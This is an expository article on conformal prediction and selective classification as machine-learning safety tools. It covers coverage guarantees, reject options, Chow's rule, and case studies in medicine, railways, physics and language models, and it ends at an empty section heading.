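# Conformal prediction and selective classification as safety tools

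## How prediction sets and reject options work

Conformal prediction and selective classification are two statistical methods for working with a machine-learning model that is sometimes wrong. Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of possible answers, built to contain the true answer at a rate the user chooses beforehand, such as 90% of the time. Selective classification keeps the single answer but lets the model decline to answer when an error is likely, usually passing the case to a person or a fallback system. In their simplest forms, both methods add only a threshold to an already trained model. The user sets this threshold with labelled examples that were not used in training.

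Researchers often recommend the two methods for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. But the standard guarantees limit how often a system errs, regardless of how much harm each error causes. Much of the disagreement about the methods as safety tools stems from this limitation.

The reject option is older than conformal prediction. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) lists Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers among the earliest studies of the reject option. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described the first form of conformal prediction in 1998.

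### Building a prediction set

A typical classifier outputs a number, called a softmax output, for each possible label. These numbers are positive and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but nothing ensures that they match how often the model is right. A model can be wrong far more than 1% of the time on labels to which it assigns 0.99. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, treat the softmax outputs as a rough signal of uncertainty that fresh data can correct.

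The most widely used version of the correction is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on one part of the data, and keep n other labelled cases aside as the calibration set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is high when the answer y fits the input x badly according to the model.
3. For each calibration case, compute the score of its true answer.
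4. Choose an error level α, such as 0.1. Sort the n scores from low to high and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
5. For a new input, compute the score of every possible answer, and return all the answers that score no higher than the threshold.

For classification, Angelopoulos and Bates use a simple score, 1 minus the label's softmax output. If the model gives the true label 0.9, the score is 0.1. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a temperature, a common score is the distance between the prediction and the true value. The prediction set is then an interval around the prediction, equally wide for every input. Dividing the distance by an estimate of the local noise gives intervals that widen where the quantity is harder to predict.

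Here is an example with made-up numbers. A classifier sorts chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis. A hospital has 99 labelled X-rays for calibration and sets α = 0.1. Since (99+1) × 0.9 = 90, the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Suppose that score is 0.80. A label then enters the set if 1 minus its softmax output is at most 0.80, which is to say if its softmax output is at least 0.20. Two new X-rays arrive:

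| | Normal | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First X-ray | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 | normal |
| Second X-ray | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 | normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis |

The first set is as informative as an ordinary prediction. The second rules nothing out, so a doctor learns from it only that the model could not narrow down the answer.

Whether hard inputs get large sets depends on the score. Suppose the classifier were much better, so that the 90th smallest score was 0.30. A label would now need a softmax output of at least 0.70 to enter the set, and the second X-ray would get an empty set. An empty set always misses the true label, so it counts towards the 10% of sets allowed to miss. Angelopoulos and Bates describe another score that adds up the softmax outputs from the most likely label down to the one in question, with a small modification that prevents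 empty sets.

The guarantee holds for any choice of score, but the choice strongly affects whether the sets are useful. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the method returns a random selection of labels, just large enough to contain the true one at the guaranteed rate.

### Why the guarantee holds

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 1−α, assuming only that the cases are exchangeable. This means that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though each draw affects the next. Cases whose distribution changes over time are generally not exchangeable.

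The proof uses the calibration scores S₁, …, Sₙ and the score Sₙ₊₁ of the true answer for the new case. The model is already fixed and the same scoring function applies to all n+1 cases, so if the cases are exchangeable, the scores are too. Assume for now that no two scores are equal. Then Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to n+1 (largest), so the probability that its rank is at most k is k/(n+1).

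The new score ranks k-th or lower exactly when it is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score. That score is the threshold, so this is also exactly when the true answer gets into the set. Coverage therefore equals k/(n+1). Because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, by less than one whole unit,

1−α ≤ coverage = k/(n+1) < 1−α + 1/(n+1).

In the X-ray example, coverage is 90/100, or exactly 90%. With 100 calibration cases, k would be 91 and coverage would be 91/101, or about 90.1%.

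The formula uses n+1 because the new case also occupies a place in the ranking. With 100 calibration cases, 90% fall at or below the 90th smallest score, but using that score as the cutoff would give a true coverage of 90/101, about 89.1%, slightly below the target.

Tied scores complicate the argument only slightly. *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025), a paper on forecasting financial risk, handles them by imagining that ties are broken at random, which makes every rank equally likely again. The actual procedure includes every answer whose score ties with the threshold, so ties can only raise coverage. They also loosen the upper limit on coverage, to which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, add the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. A model that produces only a few distinct scores could therefore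 have coverage well above the target.

When the calibration set is so small that (n+1)(1−α) is greater than n, the formula gives a position past the end of the list of scores. By convention, the threshold is then infinity, and the method returns every possible answer. Avoiding this requires at least 9 calibration cases for α = 0.1 and at least 999 for α = 0.001.

The proof does not use the model's accuracy or the shape of the data's distribution. A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but with larger sets. The upper limit applies only to coverage, so it does not limit the size of the sets. The proof does require exchangeability, which is a property of the data that the method cannot supply. The TCP paper notes alongside its proof that the financial observations in the study may not meet this assumption.

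The calibration cases also have to be separate from the training data. A model usually fits its own training examples better than new ones, so scores computed on those examples would be too low, and so would the threshold. The original form of the method, now known as full conformal prediction, avoids this problem while using all the data for both training and calibration. It adds the new input to the training data with a guessed answer, retrains the model, checks whether the guess looks out of place, and repeats this for every possible answer. Retraining that many times is impractical for a large neural network. Split conformal prediction needs only one training run but leaves less data for training.

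### Declining to answer

A selective classifier consists of two parts: a predictor f and a selection rule g that determines when to answer. If g(x) = 1, the system outputs f(x). If g(x) = 0, it abstains. Two quantities describe its performance:

answer rate = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

E is the average over the inputs the system will receive, and the loss ℓ measures how bad it is to answer f(X) when the truth is Y. The answer rate is the share of inputs that get an answer, and the selective risk is the average loss among those inputs. Most work sets the loss to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the selective risk the error rate among the answers given. If a system receives 1,000 inputs, answers 800 and gets 16 of those wrong, its answer rate is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. The definition also allows a loss that is larger for some mistakes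 than for others.

In practice, the selection rule is nearly always a threshold on a measure of confidence, the simplest being the largest softmax output. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, observe that these outputs need not be accurate probabilities, as long as they rank the inputs in roughly the right order, with likely errors at the bottom. For the same reason, rescaling the confidence values without changing their order does not change the possible trade-offs between errors and rejections.

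Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that classified 93.5% of the validation images correctly. They used about 5,000 images to set thresholds for several error limits and about 5,000 others to test those thresholds. The network is old, but the results illustrate the trade-off well. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

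| Error limit requested | Answer rate | Error rate among answers | Wrong answers per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always answer) | 100% | 6.5% | 65 |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% | 56 |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% | 35 |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 13 |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 7 |

At the strictest setting, the system abstains on about 214 of every 1,000 images. It would have answered about 58 of these incorrectly and the other 156 or so correctly.

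A perfect selection rule would accept all the inputs the model gets right before any that it gets wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure real systems against this ideal. If the model's overall accuracy is a and it answers a fraction c of the inputs, the best possible accuracy among its answers is 100% when c is at most a, and a/c when c is larger. The CIFAR-10 network could in principle have answered 93.5% of the images without a mistake, but at almost the same answer rate, the real system got 3.8% of its answers wrong.

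How close a system comes to the ideal depends heavily on the confidence measure. On ImageNet, a large image collection, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the softmax threshold with a measure based on dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and checks how much the output varies. When each system answered 60% of the images, the error rate was 10% with the softmax threshold and more than 20% with the dropout measure. Abstaining more often does not guarantee a lower error rate among the remaining answers, and can raise it if the confidence measure ranks the inputs badly enough.

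*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two common ways to choose a point on the trade-off. One is to fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximise the answer rate within that limit. The other is to fix the lowest acceptable answer rate and minimise the risk. Chow's rule instead starts from the costs of errors and abstentions. Selective risk means little without the answer rate because, as El-Yaniv and Wiener note, a system can trivially achieve zero risk by rejecting everything. Coverage likewise means little without the typical set size, since a conformal method can achieve perfect coverage by returning every possible answer.

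### Two meanings of "coverage"

"Coverage" has different meanings in the two literatures. In conformal prediction, it is the probability that the prediction set contains the truth, so a system with 90% coverage misses the truth in 10% of cases. In selective classification, it usually means the share of inputs that the classifier answers. A classifier with 90% coverage abstains on 10% of inputs, and the figure doesn't measure how often its answers are right. Raising coverage makes a conformal system more cautious but a selective classifier less cautious.

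The ambiguity gets worse when a system uses both methods. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) describes a system that decides which inputs to accept, then builds a prediction set for each one it accepts. Its "coverage" requirement refers to the share of inputs accepted, even though the output is a conformal set. Some papers offer a second name for the answer rate, such as "participation" in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026).

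### What each guarantee averages over

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over both the random draw of calibration cases and the random draw of the new case. If a very large number of hospitals each drew their own 99 X-rays, computed a threshold from them, and built a prediction set for one further X-ray, about 90% of those sets would contain the right diagnosis. A single hospital that keeps the same threshold for years may have a coverage rate somewhat above or below 90%. The average also includes every kind of patient and every diagnosis, weighted by how often each occurs.

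Selective risk is an average over answered inputs only, so it leaves out abstentions, however urgent the case and whatever happens to it afterwards. Its true value depends on a distribution that nobody knows exactly. To get a guarantee, the user has to choose the threshold with labelled data and allow for the possibility that the data are unrepresentative.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method does this. The user picks a risk limit r* and a small probability δ, and the method chooses a threshold such that

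Pr(selective risk > r*) < δ.

The probability is over the draw of the labelled sample. In the CIFAR-10 experiment δ was 0.001, so fewer than one sample in a thousand should lead to a system whose true error rate exceeds the limit. Marginal coverage averages over lucky and unlucky calibration sets, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee limits how often an unlucky set can occur. Within any one system, the risk limit still applies to the answered inputs as a whole, so the permitted errors can fall anywhere among them.

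## The case for conformal prediction, and how widely it has been adopted

Supporters value conformal prediction for three properties that follow from the proof in the previous section. It works with any trained model without retraining. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. And its guarantee holds even for small calibration sets, whereas many statistical guarantees are only approximate for small samples. Supporters often add that the prediction sets grow when the model is unsure, but this depends on the nonconformity score.

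Vladimir Vovk and Alex Gammerman, who helped develop conformal prediction in the 1990s, still make the case for it. With Nguyen, the statistician Rina Foygel Barber and others, they wrote *Preface to ‘Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction’*, which introduces a 2026 theme issue of a Royal Society journal. The preface describes distribution-free guarantees as the method's most valuable feature and cites growing demand for reliable predictions in medicine, self-driving vehicles and finance. Emmanuel Candès, another prominent statistician in the field, helped develop several of the extensions that the preface describes, including versions for data that change over time.

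Other ways of measuring a neural network's uncertainty tend to require more work or offer weaker guarantees than conformal prediction. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) notes that Bayesian methods require changes to the network and that ensembles require training many copies of it. Rescaling the softmax outputs to match observed accuracy takes little compute but has no formal guarantee.

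The conformal correction can be large. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of retinal disease screening, sets built directly from the models' probabilities contained the true answer in 0% to 37% of cases, depending on the disease and the model. The conformal correction brought coverage close to the target even for the model with the worst uncorrected sets. *Beyond Accuracy* also notes that coverage near the target does not establish clinical usefulness.

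Prediction sets can have correct average coverage without reflecting the model's uncertainty. Araz and Spannowsky (2025), in *Another Fit Bites the Dust*, show this with artificial data whose noise increases with the input. When the score was simply the distance between the prediction and the true value, the intervals had correct average coverage but were too wide where the noise was low and too narrow where it was high. Adjusting the score for local noise largely corrected this.

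Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, make a broader safety case for conformal prediction. They suggest that an unusual input should produce a large prediction set, which can act as a warning. To illustrate the danger of such inputs, they cite 11 accidents in which Tesla cars on autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles, a situation they think was missing from the training data. They also propose treating a loss of coverage as a sign that conditions have changed, and calibrating separately for each group of people so that no group gets worse coverage than the rest. Their table of AI risks lists no conformal remedy for biased predictions, for objectives that differ from what people want, or for security and privacy.

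Conformal prediction is meant to warn users about unusual inputs, but its guarantee doesn't cover this warning. If a model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar object, the usual softmax score gives a small prediction set that contains the wrong answer. Bellotti and Zhao recommend scores built to detect unusual inputs, so the user has to anticipate the problem.

*Key Takeaways for “Key Concepts in AI Safety”*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, is more reserved. It says conformal prediction can offer mathematical guarantees, but only under assumptions that are unlikely to hold in the real world. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the standard guarantee is marginal and that many situations call for something stronger. Both sides accept the theorem but disagree about how useful it is in practice.

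### The ImageNet experiments

Early conformal methods often produced prediction sets that were too big to be informative when used with large image classifiers. Angelopoulos and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS). They tested RAPS on ImageNet, where a classifier chooses among 1,000 classes.

RAPS modifies the score, described in the previous section, that adds up softmax outputs from the most likely label downwards. With 1,000 classes, most of those outputs are tiny, and the order of the least likely labels is mostly chance. If the true labels of some calibration images lie deep in this tail, the threshold has to be high enough to reach them, and every new set then takes in many irrelevant labels. RAPS adds a penalty for labels far down the list:

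score(x, y) = total softmax output of the labels ranked above y + u · (softmax output of y) + λ · max(0, rank of y − k_reg)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, which smooths the jumps between one label and the next. The penalty starts after the first k_reg labels and grows by λ with each rank after that. The usual calibration step then sets the threshold, so the coverage guarantee is unchanged.

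The researchers took nine pretrained classifiers and ran 100 trials. Each trial used 20,000 random images for calibration and 20,000 others for testing. They compared RAPS with the unpenalised score, known as adaptive prediction sets (APS), and with an uncalibrated method that adds labels until their softmax outputs total 90%. They also tried returning a fixed number of the most likely labels, chosen on the calibration data. These are the results for four of the classifiers at a 90% target:

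| Classifier | Accuracy | Coverage, uncalibrated | Average set size, uncalibrated | APS | Fixed number | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 88.9% | 17.1 | 19.7 | 2.42 | 2.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 89.5% | 9.78 | 10.4 | 2.63 | 2.11 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 89.5% | 15.5 | 16.2 | 5.72 | 4.43 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 88.5% | 75.4 | 89.1 | 6.30 | 5.32 |

The three calibrated methods all had coverage of 90.0% or 90.1%. RAPS sets were far smaller than APS sets, but only modestly smaller than sets with a fixed number of labels. RAPS has the advantage over fixed-size sets that its sets can be smaller for easy images than for hard ones.

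The team repeated the test on ImageNet-V2, a separate collection on which the classifiers do worse. ResNet-152's accuracy fell to 67%. After calibration on 5,000 of the new images, RAPS again reached 90% coverage, but its prediction sets averaged 5.69 labels instead of 2.11. The classifier didn't need retraining, but the calibration images had to come from the new collection.

Keeping sets small can make coverage uneven in a way that the overall rate doesn't show. With a strong penalty on large sets (λ = 1, k_reg = 5), ResNet-152's sets never had more than five labels. Coverage was 93% for images whose sets had at most one label, but 83% for those with four or more. With a weaker penalty (λ = 0.001), coverage stayed between 88% and 93% across all set sizes. Overall coverage was 90% in both cases. The problem can be worse on medical images. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and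 Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026), standard RAPS returned more than one label for only 10 of 17,778 organ scans, and only six of those sets contained the right label.

Angelopoulos and colleagues motivate their work with a doctor who has to rule out stomach cancer even when a stomach ache is the most likely diagnosis. But the penalty in their method, RAPS, depends only on a label's rank. A dangerous diagnosis ranked tenth gets the same penalty as a harmless one at that rank, and missing either counts as one error. In their experiments, they used error levels of 10% and 5%, which are customary in statistics, rather than deriving levels from the harm a missed label would cause.

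### The growth of research and software

Conformal prediction now has a sizeable research community. Its annual symposium held its 15th meeting in Gothenburg in September 2026, according to *Upcoming events*, a page listing the field's conferences and journal issues. The Royal Society theme issue, which Davie (2026) announced for the publisher in August, has ten articles on subjects from language models to train delays. *Preface AMAI*, the editors' preface to another special issue, calls the method the emerging "de facto standard tool" for measuring uncertainty.

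Reviews of particular fields also suggest recent growth. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) found that all the papers in its area dated from 2021 or later and that their number was rising. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* (Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2025) surveys potential applications in genomics.

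Publication counts measure researchers' interest, not use in working systems, but Nguyen and colleagues name some systems in use. The drug company AstraZeneca uses conformal and related methods so that it can test fewer compounds in the laboratory. The Washington Post has used conformal prediction to forecast ranges of election results, and Microsoft uses it in an anomaly-detection tool on its Azure cloud service. The first two uses save money or improve forecasts, so they are weak evidence that these methods prevent harm.

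Free software has made conformal prediction easy to apply, but some packages implement it incorrectly. Lalakiya (2026), in *A level is not a rank*, audited ten packages. The coverage guarantee requires the score at a specific position in the sorted calibration list, such as the 90th smallest of 99. Most numerical software takes a level, such as 0.9, and converts it to a position by its own rule, which can give a position that is too low. All seven implementations for ordinary tabular data reached the required position, but some forecasting tools did not. On one dataset, the error in the forecasting library darts reduced coverage by 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points at some calibration sizes and had no effect at others.

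The largest shortfall had a different cause. By default, the forecasting library statsforecast calibrates on only two scores, but a 90% interval would need the third smallest score, so the correct interval is infinitely wide. The library returned a finite interval instead, which on one dataset contained the true value only 58.4% of the time. Lalakiya tested 14 ways of requesting an interval from too few calibration cases across the packages, and five returned a finite number without any warning.

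### Medical images

Medicine is one of the most active areas for conformal prediction. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) lists uses for skin lesions, breast cancer, heart traces and tissue slides, and it also lists methods that limit how much of a lesion a model misses.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested conformal prediction in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. They trained an AI system to detect cancer in prostate biopsies from a Swedish screening trial, and tested it on 794 biopsies from men whose samples were not in the training data. Without conformal prediction, the system made 14 errors, 10 of them missed cancers. With conformal prediction at a 99.9% confidence level, it made one error, a missed cancer, but it gave 175 biopsies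 (22%) the set "benign or cancer", and a pathologist would need to review these.

The count of one error excludes any mistakes the pathologist might make on the 175 flagged biopsies. At the 2% error rate that Olsson and colleagues cite for pathologists, those biopsies would add three or four errors, and possibly more, since they are the cases the model could not classify with confidence.

The team calibrated separately for benign and cancerous biopsies, which gives a guarantee for each class. This is stronger than marginal coverage and better suited to cancer screening. As the previous section explained, an error level of 0.001 needs at least 999 calibration cases, in this case for each class, but the calibration set had only 471 benign and 366 cancerous biopsies. With 366 cancers, a threshold that sometimes rules out cancer can guarantee coverage of at most 366/367, or about 99.7%. The observed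 rate of one missed cancer in 354 is consistent with this, although one error is too few to estimate the true rate.

Olsson and colleagues compare their 0.1% error level with the 2% rate for pathologists. They say users can vary the level to reflect how serious an error would be clinically, but they do not quantify this. For grading how aggressive a cancer is, they chose 67% confidence because an expert panel had defined consensus as agreement by two-thirds of its members. That choice has a clinical basis, but it reflects how much experts disagree rather than the harm a wrong grade does. The guarantee failed on images from other scanners and laboratories, though the team could detect the change with 10 to 49 biopsies.

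Other medical studies choose their coverage level for convenience or by custom. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung-cancer study, set its target at 80% because 90% or 95% would have left too many patients with an ambiguous result. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* used the customary error levels of 5%, 10% and 20%. Measured coverage was slightly below target at all three levels, but the paper still describes the method as a practical safeguard for clinical use. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) raises the concern that even when the guarantee holds on average, a single hospital can have an unlucky calibration set.

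### Railway signals

*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to finding signals beside French railway lines. Two of the four authors worked with SNCF, the national railway company. The dataset had 3,414 images from 41 videos filmed from trains. A detector draws a box around each signal it finds, and the conformal step adds a margin to the boxes so that they contain the whole signal at the chosen rate.

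The simplest version gives a guarantee for each detected signal, but not for signals the detector misses. With the DiffusionDet detector and a 90% target, the enlarged boxes contained 92% of the detected signals. The average stretch was 1.53, so each side of the box became roughly one and a half times as long. A weaker detector, YOLOv5m, needed less stretching because it found few signals and located those accurately. For a train driver, a missed signal is likely to matter more than a box that cuts off a corner.

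The researchers therefore also tested guarantees for whole images, which do count missed signals. Some of these use risk control, which limits the average of a chosen loss instead of how often prediction sets miss the truth. The table shows the results for DiffusionDet, all at an error level of 10%.

| What the guarantee limits | Measured on test images | Average stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images with too many signals not fully covered (more than 25%) | 10% | 9.83 |
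| Average share of signals not fully covered | 10% | 3.22 |
| Average share of signal area not covered | 9% | 1.56 |

The strictest version makes boxes nearly ten times as long on each side, which Andéol and colleagues say are useless in practice. The most lenient version gives usable boxes, but only by accepting boxes that cover just part of a signal. Two of the detectors could not reach the 10% limit without further training, because in too many of the images they proposed no boxes that could be enlarged.

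All these guarantees hold on average. The study gives no safety analysis for its 10% error level. Its authors say that real applications will need much lower error levels, and they doubt that conformal prediction alone can reach them.

### Particle physics

Physicists at particle colliders use machine learning to identify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. Araz and Spannowsky applied conformal prediction, calibrated on 500 jets, to a classifier that sorts simulated jets into ten types with 77% accuracy. Coverage stayed close to the target at every level they tried, but at the 95% level the average prediction set contained about five of the ten types, a degree of uncertainty that the standard accuracy measures had not shown.

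The guarantee was marginal, meaning that it held only on average, and coverage at a 90% target varied with the mass of the jet. Araz and Spannowsky highlight the 68% and 95% levels, which are customary in physics. They describe conformal prediction as largely unexplored in the field, and propose that physicists routinely report set size and coverage, both overall and under different conditions, alongside accuracy.

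They also used conformal prediction to detect unusual jets. The calibration set held 500 ordinary jets, and the system raised an alarm for any new jet that looked stranger than the threshold. This limits the share of ordinary jets that cause a false alarm, but not the share of unusual jets that the system misses. With false alarms held to 5%, the system caught about 75% of some kinds of unusual jet and a smaller share of others. In a safety monitor, the same method would limit how often operators get false alarms, but not how many dangerous cases the monitor misses.

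### Language processing

Research on language models has grown especially fast. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a review by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo in the Royal Society theme issue, searched for papers from 2020 onwards and found no relevant ones before 2023. The number of papers doubled between 2024 and 2025. The initial search returned 488 papers, of which the review included 106.

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, a prediction set can list the options that the model can't rule out. Open questions have too many acceptable answers to list, so many methods instead sample several answers from the model and measure how well they agree. Other methods let the model abstain, or try to limit the share of false statements in its answers.

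Ashby and colleagues compared 30 methods and found that those using only signals such as agreement between samples had smaller coverage errors and smaller sets on average than those with access to the model's internal probabilities. They had expected the reverse, because the probabilities contain more information than the text alone. The result is useful in practice because companies often hide their models' internal probabilities. The comparison used user-specified error rates and assessed the methods by coverage and set size. Neither measures how harmful a wrong answer is, which is a separate problem for language-model safety.

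### Standards bodies, regulators and AI laboratories

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, are preparing a standard titled *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists it as a technical specification that was registered as a new project in August 2024. DIN, the German standards institute, assigns the work to a joint group on functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with systems whose failure could cause harm. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the document will define terms, compare approaches and set requirements. The project covers uncertainty quantification in general, so it is not an endorsement of conformal prediction.

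Bellotti and Zhao hope that conformal prediction will help companies demonstrate reliability to regulators under laws such as the European Union's AI Act. They do not name a regulator that has accepted a conformal guarantee as evidence of safety.

AI companies have contributed to the research. Nguyen and colleagues credit a team at Google DeepMind with "conformal training", which makes prediction sets more informative by training a model to produce small ones from the start instead of adding the conformal step afterwards. This work does not show that DeepMind relies on conformal guarantees when it decides whether a model is safe to release.

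## The case for letting a model decline to answer

A model that errs on 7% of its inputs cannot meet a 2% error limit if it has to answer all of them. If it can pass doubtful cases to someone else, it may meet the limit on the rest without retraining. This is the main argument for selective classification, and it fits medicine well because a clinician usually sees every case anyway. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* notes that the few machine-learning devices US regulators had approved for use without human supervision were all for low-risk settings. The paper proposes a middle ground in which the model gives guidance on easy cases and sends difficult ones to an expert.

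Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, separate two reasons for abstaining. An input may be ambiguous, meaning it lies near the boundary between two classes, or it may be novel, such as a patient younger than anyone in the training data. A confidence threshold mainly catches ambiguous inputs, since a network can assign very high confidence to a prediction about an input unlike any it was trained on.

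### Chow's rule

Abstaining has a cost too, such as a specialist's time. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and an abstention costs d. Let p be the probability of the most likely label for a given input. Answering with that label has an expected cost of 1−p, and any other label would cost at least as much. The cheapest policy is therefore to

answer if 1−p ≤ d, which is to say if p ≥ 1−d, and otherwise abstain.

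Under Chow's rule, a system answers only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − d, where d is the penalty for abstaining and the penalty for an error is 1. If d is 0.05, one error is as bad as 20 abstentions, and the system answers only when it is at least 95% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restricts d to values below 0.5, so that the system always abstains when its best answer is more likely wrong than right.

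Chow's second paper on the subject, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows that the error rate can be calculated from the reject rate. This works because lowering d slightly makes the system also reject inputs whose top probability is about 1−d, and a share d of these would have been errors. Preventing one more error therefore takes about ten abstentions at d = 0.1 and about a hundred at d = 0.01. The CIFAR-10 network described earlier shows the same pattern. Its first 22 abstentions per 1,000 images prevented about nine errors, but tightening the limit from 2% to 1% added 61 abstentions and prevented only five or six more errors.

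*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections only if the estimated probabilities are correct. It proposes a separate rejection threshold for each class instead.

The rule also needs a value for d, which can be hard to choose. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of setting a cost for an autopilot that disengages. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) adds that cost-based methods offer no clear guidance on guaranteeing a given accuracy with as few abstentions as possible. Many researchers therefore set a maximum error rate or a minimum answer rate instead of a cost.

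A limit on the error rate still implies a penalty for abstaining. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy. The system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, and abstains if that loss is above a threshold. In the cost-based version, the threshold is the loss assigned to abstaining. With a limit on the error rate, the threshold for a single input is at least as high as the limit and often higher. A system with a 2% limit may answer an input on which it has a 10% chance of being wrong, because many near-certain answers keep the average error rate down.

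### What abstention can achieve in theory

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked which combinations of selective risk and answer rate a learner can reach. They call a combination achievable if some learning algorithm, given a fixed amount of training data, reaches it with probability at least 1−δ. The best achievable combinations form a curve that shows the trade-off between risk and answer rate. The curve runs from a system that answers everything with the lowest error rate it can get to one that guarantees no errors and answers as much as it can.

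If the labels contain no noise and one of the candidate rules is exactly right, the optimal strategy for a system that must make no errors is to answer only when every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. Suppose a component fails above some unknown temperature, and tests show it surviving at 40 degrees and failing at 50. Every cutoff that fits these tests gives the same answer below 40 and above 50, so the system answers there and abstains in between.

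With a finite number of candidate rules, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of rejected inputs shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many rules, this guarantee may not exist. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case with linear classifiers in which any learner that ensures zero errors must reject every input. More favorable data, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, allow useful answer rates. El-Yaniv and Wiener warn that, in practice, very low error limits may require unacceptably high rejection rates.

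Real labels are usually noisy, and Wiener and El-Yaniv's *Agnostic Selective Classification* extends the theory to this case with a more modest goal. A learner that can abstain on some inputs can match the performance of the best rule in its class, although that rule may make many errors.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm makes the trade-off usable with an ordinary neural network. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence measure, a risk limit r*, a failure probability δ, and m labelled examples kept out of training. It then works as follows:

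1. Sort the m examples by confidence.
2. Try the confidence of the middle example as the threshold. Count how many examples the system would answer (M) and how many of those answers would be wrong (e).
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate by solving Σ C(M, j) bʲ (1−b)ᴹ⁻ʲ = δ/k, where the sum runs from j = 0 to e and k is log₂ m, rounded up.
4. If b is below r*, lower the threshold so that the system answers more. Otherwise raise it.
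5. Repeat the search k times, halving the remaining range each time, and return the last threshold with its bound.

The sum in step 3 is a binomial tail, the probability of seeing e or fewer errors in M answers if the true error rate were b. The algorithm finds the error rate at which so few errors would be very unlikely. Dividing δ by k allows for the k thresholds the search tries, any of which might look good by chance.

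With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.001, k is 13. A system that made no errors would still need 943 answered examples to bring the bound below 1%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the algorithm to ImageNet, with about 25,000 images for choosing thresholds and about 25,000 for testing. They used two measures of error. The top-1 error counts an answer as wrong if the most likely label is wrong, while the top-5 error counts it as wrong only if the true label is not among the five most likely. These are the answer rates for the ResNet-50 network, with δ = 0.001:

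| Error limit requested | Answer rate, top-5 | Answer rate, top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38.1% | not reported |
| 2% | 59.4% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| 10% | not reported | 65.0% |
| 25% | not reported | 96.1% |

The measured error rate was below the limit in every case shown. To meet a 2% limit on top-5 error, the network had to abstain on about 40% of the images, and on about three-quarters of them when only its top guess counted.

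The guarantee applies to the bound the algorithm returns, not to the limit the user requested. If the confidence measure is poor, the returned bound can be well above the limit, so the user has to compare the two. The algorithm also counts all errors equally. Geifman and El-Yaniv leave full control of false-positive and false-negative rates to future work.

### Training a model to abstain

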